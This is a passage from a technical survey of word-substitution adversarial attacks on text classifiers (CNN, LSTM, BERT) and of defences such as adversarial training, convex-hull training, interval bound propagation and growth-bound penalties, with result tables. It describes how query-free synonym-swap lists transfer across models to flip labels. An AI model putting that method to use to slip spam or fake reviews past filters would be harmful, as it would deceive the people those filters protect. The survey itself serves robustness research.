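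Examples made for one architecture fool another 33% to 39% of the time. If an LSTM and a CNN shared nothing, an example made for one would fool the other no more often than a random rewording of the same text. The rates are too high for that, since these networks label about nine in ten unedited AG News items correctly. But they are also clearly below the rates for retrained copies, so some of the harm comes from what the two networks have in common and some from the architecture.

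Attacks on several models at once give further evidence that different models share some weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits of several models and searched for edits that changed the average. An edit that exploits a quirk of one model has little effect on an average of six, so the search favours edits that affect all of them. The resulting examples transferred better than those made against a single model, and in some cases better than those made against a retrained copy of the target. Adding models beyond six brought smaller gains.

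### Replacement rules that need no access to the model

If many models share a weakness, an attacker should be able to list the word swaps that exploit it. Yuan and colleagues built such a list by trying every allowed swap in the training texts, one at a time. For each swap and each correct label, they recorded the average change in the logits of a six-model ensemble. They then attacked new texts without querying the target model, applying the most harmful swaps on the list to replace up to 30% of the words.

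Some of the resulting texts fooled all 63 models. In one news item, House lawmakers decide to "contract" the space agency's budget instead of "cut" it. Another has "Chairman Bush" instead of "President Bush". Most didn't fool every model, but on average the rules succeeded on 69.0% of AG News items and 87.7% of MR sentences.

They made a second list of swaps from word counts alone, ranking each swap by how differently its two words are distributed over the labels in the training data. The table compares the attack success rates of both lists with those of the two searches, which query the target model.

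| Attack | AG News, LSTM | AG News, CNN | MR, LSTM | MR, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from word counts | 45.1% | 39.7% | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Rules from six models | 75.9% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 89.1% |
| PWWS | 64.1% | 76.1% | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| Genetic search | 80.7% | 88.7% | 97.4% | 96.6% |

On MR, a list compiled from the training sentences alone, without training a network, succeeds against both architectures more than 84% of the time. This is the best evidence in these studies that the networks learn the same uneven word counts. Some entries on the model-based list look accidental. In the MR training data, "toilet" occurs only in negative sentences and "bathroom" only in positive ones, and "network" and "web" are split the same way.

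The count-based rules work only about half as well on AG News. Its training set has 120,000 items, compared with roughly 9,000 sentences for MR, so chance should produce fewer uneven counts. But AG News also has longer texts and four labels instead of two, and its topics may depend on names and technical terms that have few synonyms. The comparison is consistent with the theory of chance links, but these other differences keep it from being a proper test.

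Some flipped labels in the table aren't mistakes. One rule replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive sentences, and another replaces "brilliant" with "brainy". A reader might well change the label too, and such swaps would change the predictions of all kinds of networks equally well. The 30% limit allows six swaps in a 20-word sentence. Yuan and colleagues don't report what six random synonym swaps would do, so the table can't separate the effect of well-chosen swaps from that of heavy editing.

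In *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020), Singh, Joshi and colleagues found replacement rules that flipped a CNN's labels on Amazon electronics reviews, such as changing "good" to "fantastic" before a noun. They then applied the rules to an LSTM. With up to three changes per review, the CNN's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 85.7% and the LSTM's from 89.1% to 84.9%. The LSTM lost almost as much accuracy as the CNN (4.2 points compared with 4.4), although the team had found the rules without using the LSTM.

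The edits may have flipped different reviews in the two models, since the accuracies don't show which reviews changed. "Fantastic" is also stronger praise than "good", so a model that becomes more positive is partly responding to a difference in meaning. In one negative review, the phrase "with good reception is difficult" became "with fantastic reception is difficult", and the predicted probability of "negative" fell from 56% to 33%. The stronger praise made the prediction more positive, even though the sentence says that such reception is hard to get. Any model that mostly counts positive and negative words would make this error, whether it uses windows or a recurrent state.

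### Which claims about architecture hold up

A model can have this weakness without max pooling or recurrent gates. Naive Bayes, which has neither, loses half of its accuracy on Yelp, and the averaging feedforward model of Jia and colleagues, which also lacks both, loses almost all of its accuracy on IMDB. Pooling and gates can still determine which words an attacker needs to change. If they had no such effect, adversarial examples would transfer as well between a CNN and an LSTM as between two CNNs, but Yuan and colleagues found that they transfer less well.

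A general ranking of CNNs and LSTMs has little support. The CNN does better in most comparisons, and much better on fake news and spam, but changing the attack can reverse which of the same two trained models does better. Someone choosing between them for review classification would learn more from testing both against the edits they expect than from any published ranking.

Encoding has the most consistent effect. Yuan and colleagues found that a difference in tokenisation reduced transfer more than any other difference, in both datasets and under both attacks. In the Yelp experiment by Kuleshov and colleagues, the character CNN kept an accuracy of at least 88% on texts made to fool the other three models. But reading characters mainly protects a model against attacks designed for other models. When the attack targeted the character CNN directly, its accuracy fell to 49.8% on Yelp and 11.0%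 on fake news.

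## What retraining reveals about the cause

Researchers can test an explanation by removing the supposed cause, retraining the network and repeating the attack. Each of the four views leads to a different remedy.

If networks respond too sharply to small changes, penalizing steep responses should narrow the robustness gap even when the training texts stay the same. If networks have learned accidental links between words and labels, the training texts need to change, and edited copies with the correct labels should weaken those links. If the encoding is at fault, a repair before the first layer, such as a spelling corrector, should help without changes to the rest of the network. If many edits change the meaning, a network that keeps its label through every permitted swap will also keep it when a swap reverses the opinion. It should therefore do worse on ordinary reviews, where those words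 matter.

### Adding edited texts to the training data

The simplest remedy is to train the network on its own mistakes. Alzantot and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial examples from IMDB training reviews, added them to the training set and retrained their LSTM from scratch. The new LSTM labelled almost all of the 1,000 examples correctly, apparently because it had memorised them, but it was no more robust on the test reviews.

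Lei and colleagues had more success. They attacked a random fifth of the training texts by paraphrasing both sentences and words, then added the altered texts to the training set with the correct labels. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining.

| Texts | LSTM, attacked | CNN, attacked | LSTM, unedited | CNN, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 30.0% → 46.7% | 23.1% → 44.4% | 96.4% → 97.3% | 93.6% → 94.9% |
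| Fake news | 16.5% → 32.7% | 35.4% → 40.0% | 93.3% → 94.5% | 93.1% → 93.8% |
| Spam | 31.1% → 50.1% | 48.6% → 54.2% | 99.7% → 99.5% | 99.1% → 99.2% |

A fifth of the Yelp training set is 112,000 reviews, over a hundred times as many examples as Alzantot and colleagues added. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because a fifth of the fake-news articles is only about 1,070, and the LSTM's accuracy under attack still nearly doubled. Those examples made up a sixth of the enlarged training set, compared with about 4% in the IMDB experiment, so their share may matter more than their number. The two attacks also differ, and the patterns an automatic paraphraser produces may be easier for a network to learn than those a genetic search produces.

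Clean accuracy rose in five of the six cases. This fits the theory of accidental links, because a link unrelated to the opinion doesn't help with new texts. However, the rises are at most 1.3 points, which random differences between training runs could produce. Most of the weakness also remained after retraining, and the attack still flipped about 52% of the Yelp reviews that the LSTM labelled correctly.

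Jia and colleagues added four versions of each IMDB review to the training data, reworded at random rather than by an attack. The CNN's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from about 8% to 35.2%. Adding up to 64 versions per review still didn't make the CNN highly robust.

A network can learn from some combinations of word substitutions without seeing them all, which weakens the usual explanation that training covers too few versions of each review. Even 64 versions are a tiny share of the median 10³¹ permitted per review. But a review with 100 replaceable words and five substitutes for each has only 500 different swaps among its 6¹⁰⁰ versions, and a modest number of random versions would include them all.

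Randomly edited versions are also weak training material because the network usually labels them correctly already, which leaves little error to learn from. It would learn more from texts in which many swaps shift the prediction in the same direction, but random sampling almost never produces them.

### Moving the word vectors during training

Takeru Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow brought a different form of adversarial training to text classification in 2017. Their method shifts the word vectors in the direction that worsens the prediction, without changing the words themselves. In the simplest version, each training step has three parts.

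1. Run a review through the network and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to all the numbers in its word vectors.
2. Move the vectors by r = ε g / ‖g‖, a step of fixed length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss at the shifted vectors.

In full, the aim is to find weights that minimise the average over the training texts of

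max L(v + r, y), taken over all shifts r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where v stands for the review's word vectors, y for its label and L for the loss. The method first scales the word vectors to a standard size. Otherwise the network could escape the penalty by making its vectors so long that a step of length ε hardly mattered.

The method trains the network only to keep its predictions stable in a small region around each review. The shifted vectors usually correspond to no real words, and the training adds no synonyms or new texts, so the method tests the sensitivity view largely in isolation.

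Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, applied a version of this method to IMDB. They drew a ball around each word's vector, tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result. Under the genetic attack, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 20.1% for a bidirectional LSTM and from 7.0% to 36.7% for a CNN. Both networks still misclassified most reviews under the attack.

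A ball around a word's vector is a poor match for the word's set of synonyms. Some synonyms of "good" may lie far from it, and a ball large enough to include them extends equally far in every other direction. In GloVe's vectors, where antonyms can be close neighbours, the ball may include "bad" before it is large enough to include every synonym. Training then pushes the network to ignore the difference between "good" and "bad", which it needs to classify sentiment.

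Dong and colleagues therefore replaced the ball with the convex hull of the permitted words, the set of all weighted averages of their vectors:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1.

During training, the attacker mixes words and adjusts the weights of each mixture to raise the loss. A penalty on even mixtures pushes each one towards a single real word. Without this penalty, the trained CNN's accuracy was 75.1% under the genetic attack but only 61.6% under PWWS. With a suitable penalty, it was 78.2% and 75.7%. Training on points that resemble real words evidently protects better against attacks that substitute real words.

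The loss also includes a term, absent from ordinary training, that grows when the network's predictions for the original and the shifted text differ. The table compares accuracy on unedited IMDB reviews and under the genetic attack. The box is part of a method that Jia and colleagues developed.

| Region around each word | LSTM, unedited | LSTM, attacked | CNN, unedited | CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
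| None (ordinary training) | 88.5% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 7.0% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 84.5% | 36.7% |
| Box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Convex hull | 82.5% | 79.0% | 81.7% | 78.2% |

Retraining with the convex hull shrinks the robustness gap from 87.5 points for the LSTM and 80.2 for the CNN to 3.5 points for both. Clean accuracy falls by about 6 points, as expected if the edits change the meaning, but the fall could have other causes.

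The ball's poor result doesn't settle how much a network can gain without a list of synonyms. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, varied the limit on the size of the shifts while training BERT on AG News. With a limit of 0.01, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8%, barely above the 19.1% for an undefended BERT. With a limit of 0.1, it was 43.6%, and accuracy on unaltered text didn't fall. They took several gradient steps for each text, which finds more harmful shifts than a single step.

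### Training against a guaranteed worst case

All of these methods search for harmful inputs during training, and a search can miss some. Jia and colleagues instead calculated a limit on the damage that any combination of permitted swaps could do. Their technique, interval bound propagation, tracks a range of possible values through the network rather than a single value.

It starts by drawing a box around the vectors of a word and its permitted substitutes. In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, and a neuron multiplies the first by 1.5, adds the second and subtracts 0.5.

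| Word | First number | Second number | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| horrific | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| dreadful | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The first number ranges from 1.2 to 2.0 and the second from 0.1 to 0.9. At the centre of this box, (1.6, 0.5), the output is

1.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.4.

The output can move away from that value by at most the sum of each weight's size times half the width of its range:

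1.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.4 = 1.0.

The output must therefore lie between 1.4 and 3.4. An activation function such as ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the range gives the new range. ReLU leaves this range unchanged, and the next layer's calculation starts from it.

Suppose the margin in favour of "negative" is this output minus 2.0. The three real words give margins of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, so the label is correct for all of them. But the lower bound on the margin is −0.6, so the method can't certify the text. The bound comes from the corner (1.2, 0.1), which combines the first number of "horrific" with the second number of "dreadful" and doesn't correspond to any real word. Every certificate the method gives is valid, but it can fail to certify a text that is safe.

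An LSTM also multiplies uncertain quantities. To find the range of a product, we multiply the endpoints of the two ranges in all four combinations and take the smallest and largest results. If a forget gate lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and a memory entry between −1.0 and 0.5, the part of the memory that survives lies between −0.9 and 0.45. If the new input contributes between −0.2 and 0.4, the next memory entry lies between −1.1 and 0.85. Its range has widened from 1.5 to 1.95 in one step, and a long review has hundreds of steps. Some of this widening is artificial, because the calculation uses the worst value for each gate separately, although all the gates depend on the same word.

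The training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss at the worst point inside the final bounds:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss.

Jia and colleagues started training with tiny boxes and gradually enlarged them while raising κ from zero. Starting with full-sized boxes reduced the CNN's certified accuracy by 5 points. They also added a layer that transformed the GloVe vectors before the boxes were computed, so that training could arrange synonyms to fit tightly in a box. Without that layer, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

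The table gives results for 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack, since a better search might find more errors.

| Model | Augmented, attacked | Augmented, certified | Certified training, attacked | Certified training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 34.6% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CNN | 35.2% | 0.3% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
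| LSTM | 33.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Certified training raised the CNN's accuracy under attack to 75%, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after augmentation. This figure is an upper limit on accuracy against the worst allowed edits, because an attack can miss edits that would change a prediction. The share of reviews certified as correct under every allowed edit is a lower limit. The two limits differ by 0.8 percentage points for the CNN with certified training, but for the augmented CNN the true figure could be between 0.3% and 35.2%.

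Computing the proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. However, each pass through the data during training took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

The LSTM came last here, more likely because the bounds on long chains of gates are loose than because the design is recurrent. When Dong and colleagues trained on convex hulls instead of boxes, their LSTM did slightly better than their CNN, with 79.0% against 78.2%. A comparison of architectures after robust training therefore partly measures how well each one suits the training method.

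Certified training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because the network reached only 86% on its own training reviews. Making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because the network treats some words as equivalent when they differ in sentiment, but accuracy figures alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

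The attack often needed many swaps to change the ordinary CNN's prediction. Certified training almost eliminated errors that took many swaps, so the attack either succeeded with a couple of swaps or failed. The certified CNN also usually had low confidence in its prediction before the review was edited. It had given the unedited review's label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of its remaining errors, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN and 87% for the augmented one.

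One would expect this result if many small effects had been adding up and retraining had stopped them from doing so. The remaining cases are reviews close to the decision boundary, where one or two words determine the label.

The experiment also shows that classifiers using convolution, recurrence or averaging aren't necessarily fragile. A CNN with the same kinds of layer can correctly classify every permitted version of about three in four reviews. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a network, but the success of the worst-case loss doesn't explain why, because that loss would suppress a harmful response to a synonym whether it came from a chance word count, an awkward vector or a steep layer.

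### Limiting the slope without a list of synonyms

A newer method comes closer to testing the sensitivity view by itself, because its training loss uses neither edited texts nor a list of synonyms. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalise what they call a growth bound matrix. Each entry M_ij is a limit on how steeply output i of a layer can respond to input j:

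|∂F_i/∂x_j| ≤ M_ij, for every input x in the allowed range.

If M_ij limits how strongly output i responds to input j, then changing each input j by δ_j changes output i by at most the sum of M_ij |δ_j| over all the inputs. For example, if the limits are 0.5 and 0.2 for two inputs that change by 0.8 and 0.4, the output changes by at most 0.48. This bound holds over the whole distance of a word swap, unlike a prediction from the gradient.

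As a CNN filter slides along the text, it multiplies the same number in a word vector by different weights, and the limit for that number is the largest of these weights in absolute value. Max pooling can't make the slope steeper, since it passes on the output of only one window.

For an LSTM, the matrix covers a single step and limits the output's response to the current word, the previous output and the old memory. The response to the old memory, for instance, is

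output gate × forget gate × slope of the hyperbolic tangent.

The method calculates the range of each factor and combines the ranges. The training loss then balances the sum of all the matrix entries against the ordinary loss.

Bouri and Saoud compared the method with several others on IMDB. Each table cell gives the CNN's accuracy first and the bidirectional LSTM's second. Synonym encoding gives related words the same code.

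| Training | Unedited | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% / 89.1% | 0.6% / 0.2% | 2.6% / 1.6% | 1.4% / 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% / 77.6% | 75.9% / 67.5% | 76.0% / 67.8% | 75.9% / 67.6% |
| Convex hull | 84.8% / 84.3% | 74.0% / 74.2% | 75.5% / 76.8% | 74.5% / 75.5% |
| Synonym encoding | 87.6% / 86.8% | 62.2% / 61.9% | 63.5% / 63.7% | 61.5% / 62.2% |
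| Growth bounds | 90.2% / 89.6% | 76.3% / 76.8% | 76.6% / 77.8% | 84.3% / 84.3% |

In the table, the two networks trained with growth bounds match or beat the other methods under every attack, and they also label unedited reviews slightly better than their ordinary counterparts. If this holds up, robustness doesn't require a large loss of clean accuracy, and the 8-point loss in Jia and colleagues' CNN reflects the use of interval bounds more than the meaning of the swaps.

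On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, the CNN's accuracy under the three attacks was 66% to 67% with this method, compared with 5% to 7% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, while the LSTM's fell by 1.7 points. One pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds for the LSTM with this method, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

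The CNN's leads of less than a point under PWWS and the genetic attack are too small to matter with 1,000 test reviews. Its lead of over 8 points under particle swarm is larger than chance would explain, but odd, because particle swarm was the strongest of the four searches in Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT and cut the ordinary networks' accuracy here to almost zero. The search could look weak against a network with flatter responses if it ran out of attempts.

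Bouri and Saoud call 84.3% certified robust accuracy, but their results list the same figure as accuracy under the particle-swarm attack. This means only that one search failed to change the model's correct predictions on that share of the reviews, so the figure isn't comparable with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified.

The matrix also leaves out part of the network. For the CNN, it covers the filters and the pooling but not the final layer, which produces the logits. Halving a CNN's filter weights and constants and doubling the weights of its final layer would halve the penalty without changing the predictions. The fall in the total from about 10,475 to 4,010 therefore doesn't by itself show that the predictions became less sensitive. The accuracies under attack are better evidence that they did.

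The result still gives the sensitivity view some support. The CNN's gap under the genetic attack fell from 87 points to about 14, even though the training reviews and their uneven word counts were the same. Accidental links in the data are therefore not enough to make a network fragile. But a penalty on steep responses also limits how strongly a network can react to a neutral word, so it could work by stopping those links from gaining influence.

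### Repairing the data or the encoding

A remedy aimed at accidental links between words and labels would rebalance the texts and leave the loss function unchanged. In counterfactual editing, an editor changes as few words as possible to reverse a review's verdict, and the new version is added to the training set with the opposite label. If a neutral word occurs in 15 positive and 10 negative reviews and the editors leave it in, it ends up in 25 of each. Its log-ratio is then zero, whether the original imbalance came from chance or from reviewers' real habits.

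Such pairs also require the network to change its label when a small edit reverses the opinion, which training on synonyms does not. A classifier that had become robust by ignoring too many words would fail on them, so they would be a useful check on the methods above. However, they can't balance a word that never occurs in the original reviews, and rare words would still have few examples.

The most drastic repair to the encoding is to give all synonyms the same code. If "certainly" and "definitely" enter the network as the same vector, swapping them can't change the prediction. But similar words form chains, with one word close to a second and the second close to a third, so words with opposite meanings end up with the same code.

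Jia and colleagues calculated that if all words linked by a chain of permitted swaps were grouped together, one group in a 50,000-word vocabulary would contain 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% would have no synonyms.

Dong and colleagues tested this kind of grouping on IMDB. Accuracy was 71.3% both on unedited reviews and under attack. The gap had disappeared, but only because the classifier could no longer distinguish many words that matter. A program that labelled every review "positive" would also have no gap, with 50% accuracy in both cases. A closed gap is therefore evidence about the cause only if the model still classifies reviews well.

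The synonym encoding in Bouri and Saoud's comparison kept far more information. With it, the CNN's accuracy was 87.6% on clean text, but the attacks still reduced this to about 62%. Many of the attackers' swaps must have been between words with different codes, because accuracy wouldn't have fallen at all if every swapped pair had shared a code.

In a more revealing experiment, Dong and colleagues froze the word vectors from their convex-hull training and trained new networks on them in the ordinary way, with no other defence.

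| Frozen vectors | LSTM, unedited | LSTM, attacked | CNN, unedited | CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 88.5% | 7.9% | 86.4% | 8.6% |
| From convex-hull training | 84.1% | 73.4% | 84.2% | 72.0% |

The models kept nearly all of their robustness, even though the layers above the vectors had never been trained on adversarial examples. The same layers are much more robust when they receive different vectors, so gates, filters and pooling can't cause the weakness by themselves.

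The other views can also account for this result, though it looks like strong support for the encoding view. If training has moved the vectors of synonyms close together, each swap changes the input less, so even a steep network's output changes less. It is also harder to train the network to form separate links for "certainly" and "definitely" when their vectors almost coincide. The experiment traces much of the weakness to the relation between word vectors and later layers, but it doesn't show which of them is responsible.

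The obvious repair for misspellings is to put a spelling corrector in front of the classifier, and Bouri and Saoud regard spell checkers as often sufficient against character edits. If the corrector turns "terrbile" back into "terrible", the network receives the word's usual vector, and the word again counts as evidence of sentiment. The corrector doesn't change "horrific", which is correctly spelled, so this repair distinguishes failures on misspellings from failures on correctly spelled words quite clearly. It can go wrong when a misspelling is closer to some other word, or when the edit has produced a real word.

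### Edits that training did not cover

Most of these defences train on the same kind of substitutes that the attacker later uses, but someone posting fake reviews could choose from a different list. To test what happens when the lists differ, Li and colleagues trained BERT on AG News with three defences. SAFER averages the model's predictions over randomly reworded versions of a text, DNE trains on mixtures of synonym vectors, and the third is Dong and colleagues' convex-hull method. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack, where an undefended BERT scores 19.1%.

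| Defence | Defender uses the attacker's list | Defender uses its own list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| Convex hull | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Each defence lost more than half of its gain, even though the defenders' synonym list, built from GloVe vectors, overlapped considerably with the attacker's, which came from counter-fitted vectors. About 70% of the words on the defenders' list also appeared on the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Protection against entirely unfamiliar swaps could therefore be even weaker.

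Li and colleagues did better with a method that used no list. They trained BERT with larger shifts of its word vectors and more steps to find them, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 51.5%. This supports the idea that lowering sensitivity in general protects against swaps that nobody anticipated. But the advantage depended on the attack. Against BERT-Attack, whose substitutes come from a language model, accuracy was 41.8% with the larger shifts and 43.9% with an earlier version that used smaller shifts.

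For CNNs and LSTMs, Bouri and Saoud's comparison might contain similar evidence. They describe the three attacks as using WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet, but they also limit all three to the eight nearest neighbours in GloVe's space. The interval-trained CNN's accuracy stays at about 76% under each attack. If each attack kept its own source of words, this would show that the CNN's protection extends to unfamiliar swaps, but if all three drew on one list, it would show only that the three searches found much the same errors. The near-identical figures fit a shared list better.

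A stronger search can also break a defence without any new kind of edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-level model against letter flips but could run only a fast, approximate attack during training. Jia and colleagues point out that a slower, more thorough search still fooled the retrained model.

Insertions and deletions are harder to cover. Interval bounds need a fixed set of alternatives at each position, and Bouri and Saoud leave edits that change the length of a text to future work. A CNN certified against every permitted synonym in a review has no guarantee when three words are added at the front, because the added words create windows that the certificate does not include.

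## Whether pretrained transformers and later models share the weakness

Since about 2018, most text classifiers have started from a network pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. BERT, for example, was pretrained to predict hidden words in sentences. A researcher then adds an output layer and continues the training on labelled reviews, which is called fine-tuning. Pretraining exposes the network to "horrific" in far more contexts than any collection of reviews contains.

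BERT is also a transformer, which reads by self-attention instead of using windows or a running state. At each position i, the network computes a score for every word j in the text:

s_ij = x_i · (W x_j),

where x_i and x_j are the two words' vectors and W is learned. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the new vector at position i is a weighted average of transformed versions of all the words. If the scores at "good" are 2 for "not", 1 for "good" itself and 0 for "film", the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so "not" strongly affects the new vector. BERT repeats this in 12 layers.

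BERT's tokeniser splits unfamiliar words into parts, so the model rarely uses an "unknown" vector. BERT also differs from the older networks in its architecture and pretraining, and any of these three differences could make it more robust.

### One changed word in an LSTM and in a transformer

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, tried to separate two of these differences. They compared a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and a small transformer without pretraining. On Yelp reviews, clean accuracy was 90.7% for the LSTM, 93.7% for BERT and 87.3% for the small transformer. Each attack could change one word per review, and the test used 100 reviews that all three models labelled correctly. The table shows how often the attacks flipped the label.

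| Edit | LSTM | Transformer without pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Any word, replaced with a listed synonym | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Word with the highest attention score, any replacement | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Word with the lowest attention score, any replacement | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Most influential word, any replacement | 79% | 53% | 52% |

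Under the synonym attack, self-attention seems to account for a fall of 12 points and pretraining for another 9. With 100 reviews, each difference is only about twice its standard error. The small transformer has just three layers, so the second fall, from 15% to 6%, also includes the effect of a larger network.

When the attacker can replace the most influential word with any word in the vocabulary, pretraining makes almost no difference (53% against 52%). One would expect this if pretraining mainly teaches a model which words are interchangeable. That knowledge helps a model keep its label when "nice" becomes "pleasant", but not when "good" becomes "bad". BERT does much better than the small transformer in the two attention-based rows, perhaps because its attention scores are a poorer guide to which words matter.

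Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that many of the edits in the last row reverse the opinion. They therefore ran a version that picks the replacement closest to the original, measured by the model's own sentence vectors. This version flipped 78% of the LSTM's labels and 50% of BERT's. One edit that changed BERT's label produced "The desserts here are absolutely great soluble !", which is odd but still positive.

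Human raters then labelled the edited reviews. Their answers matched the true label only 52.1% of the time for texts that fooled the LSTM and 68.8% for those that fooled BERT. If those shares apply to all successful attacks, genuine errors would be about 41% of the reviews for the LSTM and 34% for BERT. BERT's 28-point advantage would then shrink to about 6 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The raters didn't judge the synonym edits, so BERT's advantage there may be more reliable.

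Hsieh and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for self-attention's advantage. If one word's vector changes by Δ, then at every other position only one of the raw attention scores changes, and it changes by x_i · (WΔ). Suppose the word vectors point in random directions in a space of d dimensions. The average size of this change is then at most

C‖Δ‖ / √d,

where C depends on the size of the learned weights. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so the typical change is at most about a twenty-eighth of C‖Δ‖. In a plain recurrent network, by contrast, the new word alters every later state.

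The theorem is narrower than the claim because it assumes that word vectors point in random directions, whereas trained vectors for similar words lie close together. The proof also puts no limit on how much the new word's own vector contributes to the weighted average at every position. Hsieh and colleagues measured how far a one-word attack moved the networks' internal vectors, relative to their original length. The vectors moved by 0.83 in the LSTM and 0.56 in BERT, a much smaller difference than the theorem might suggest.

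One row of the table contradicts the paper's conclusion that self-attentive models are consistently more robust. Replacing the word with the lowest attention score flipped twice as many labels in the small transformer as in the LSTM. For that transformer, the words with the highest and lowest scores were almost equally good targets, so its attention scores are a poor guide to which words determine the label. BERT's scores are a poor guide too, since attacking the highest-scoring word succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 52% for the most influential word.

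BERT's advantage over the LSTM also depends on the task. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, replacing a single word with a synonym changed 63% of the LSTM's labels and 56% of BERT's.

### Examples made for one model and tried on another

BERT looks even more robust in transfer tests. Yuan and colleagues included BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT among their 63 models. On AG News, adversarial examples made against LSTMs fooled these three 19.0% of the time on average, while examples made against the three fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Among the BERT-type models, those with more pretraining data were fooled less often by transferred examples.

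Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models spread their "attention" over more words, so changing a few of them does less harm. If they mean that the prediction depends on more words, there is some support for this, since TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words to fool BERT on IMDB, compared with 5.1% for an LSTM and 3.5% for a CNN. Attention weights alone would be weaker evidence, because they did poorly at identifying the important words in Hsieh and colleagues' tests.

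Differences in encoding may explain much of the low transfer rate. The table gives Yuan and colleagues' transfer rates by type of input. The word, character and ELMo columns cover LSTMs and CNNs. The word-level models in the first column started from random vectors.

| Made against | Fooled word-level models | Fooled character models | Fooled ELMo models | Fooled BERT-type models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
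| Word-level models | 45.7% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| Character models | 26.1% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo models | 40.6% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT-type models | 34.8% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

Even without pretraining or self-attention, the character models resist adversarial examples made for word-level models almost as well as BERT does. Neither the character models nor BERT replaces a rare synonym with an "unknown" vector.

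Encoding can't be the whole explanation. The models in the other three columns all use a different encoding from character models, yet examples made against character models still fool BERT-type models least. The 7.5-point gap between BERT-type and word-level models in that row must have some other source, such as pretraining or self-attention. Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee resistance either, because ELMo also learned from a large body of text, and examples from every source fool ELMo models more often than they fool BERT.

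The lopsided rates on AG News may partly reflect how hard each model is to attack. When a search takes longer to flip BERT's label, it changes the text more, and some of those changes will also affect an LSTM. The difference is much smaller on film reviews. Jin and colleagues found that 12.1% of the IMDB examples made against their LSTM fooled BERT, and 14.9% of those made against BERT fooled the LSTM. Their IMDB results don't support their conclusion that examples made against BERT transfer better than others, since BERT's examples fooled the CNN 15.9% of the time and the LSTM's fooled it 25.1% of the time.

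### Attacks aimed at BERT itself

An attacker who can query BERT doesn't need examples made for another model. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler directly against each of their three networks under the same rules. The table shows accuracy under attack on sentiment data, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Texts | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR sentences | 2.8% (78.0%) | 3.1% (80.7%) | 11.5% (86.0%) |
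| IMDB reviews | 0.0% (89.2%) | 0.3% (89.8%) | 13.6% (90.9%) |
| Yelp reviews | 1.1% (93.8%) | 2.1% (96.0%) | 6.6% (97.0%) |

BERT does best each time, but it still loses most of its accuracy. It also takes more queries to attack, averaging 1,134 per IMDB review, compared with 666 for the LSTM and 524 for the CNN.

BERT's accuracy was 87.9% on IMDB examples made to fool the LSTM, close to its accuracy on unedited reviews, but 13.6% when the search targeted BERT itself. These results are compatible because a search keeps whichever edits hurt the model it is querying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one synonym lowers the LSTM's margin by 1.0 and BERT's by 0.1, while another does the reverse. A search against the LSTM picks the first synonym, which barely affects BERT, and a search against BERT picks the second. Both models can therefore have many harmful synonyms even if few synonyms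 harm both.

A control experiment shows that BERT's predictions still depend heavily on particular words. Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words as in their attack but chose the positions at random, while still picking the most damaging substitute at each. BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% with random positions and 11.5% when the attack targeted the most important words. On AG News, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. The choice of positions would have mattered much less if BERT had relied evenly on the whole text.

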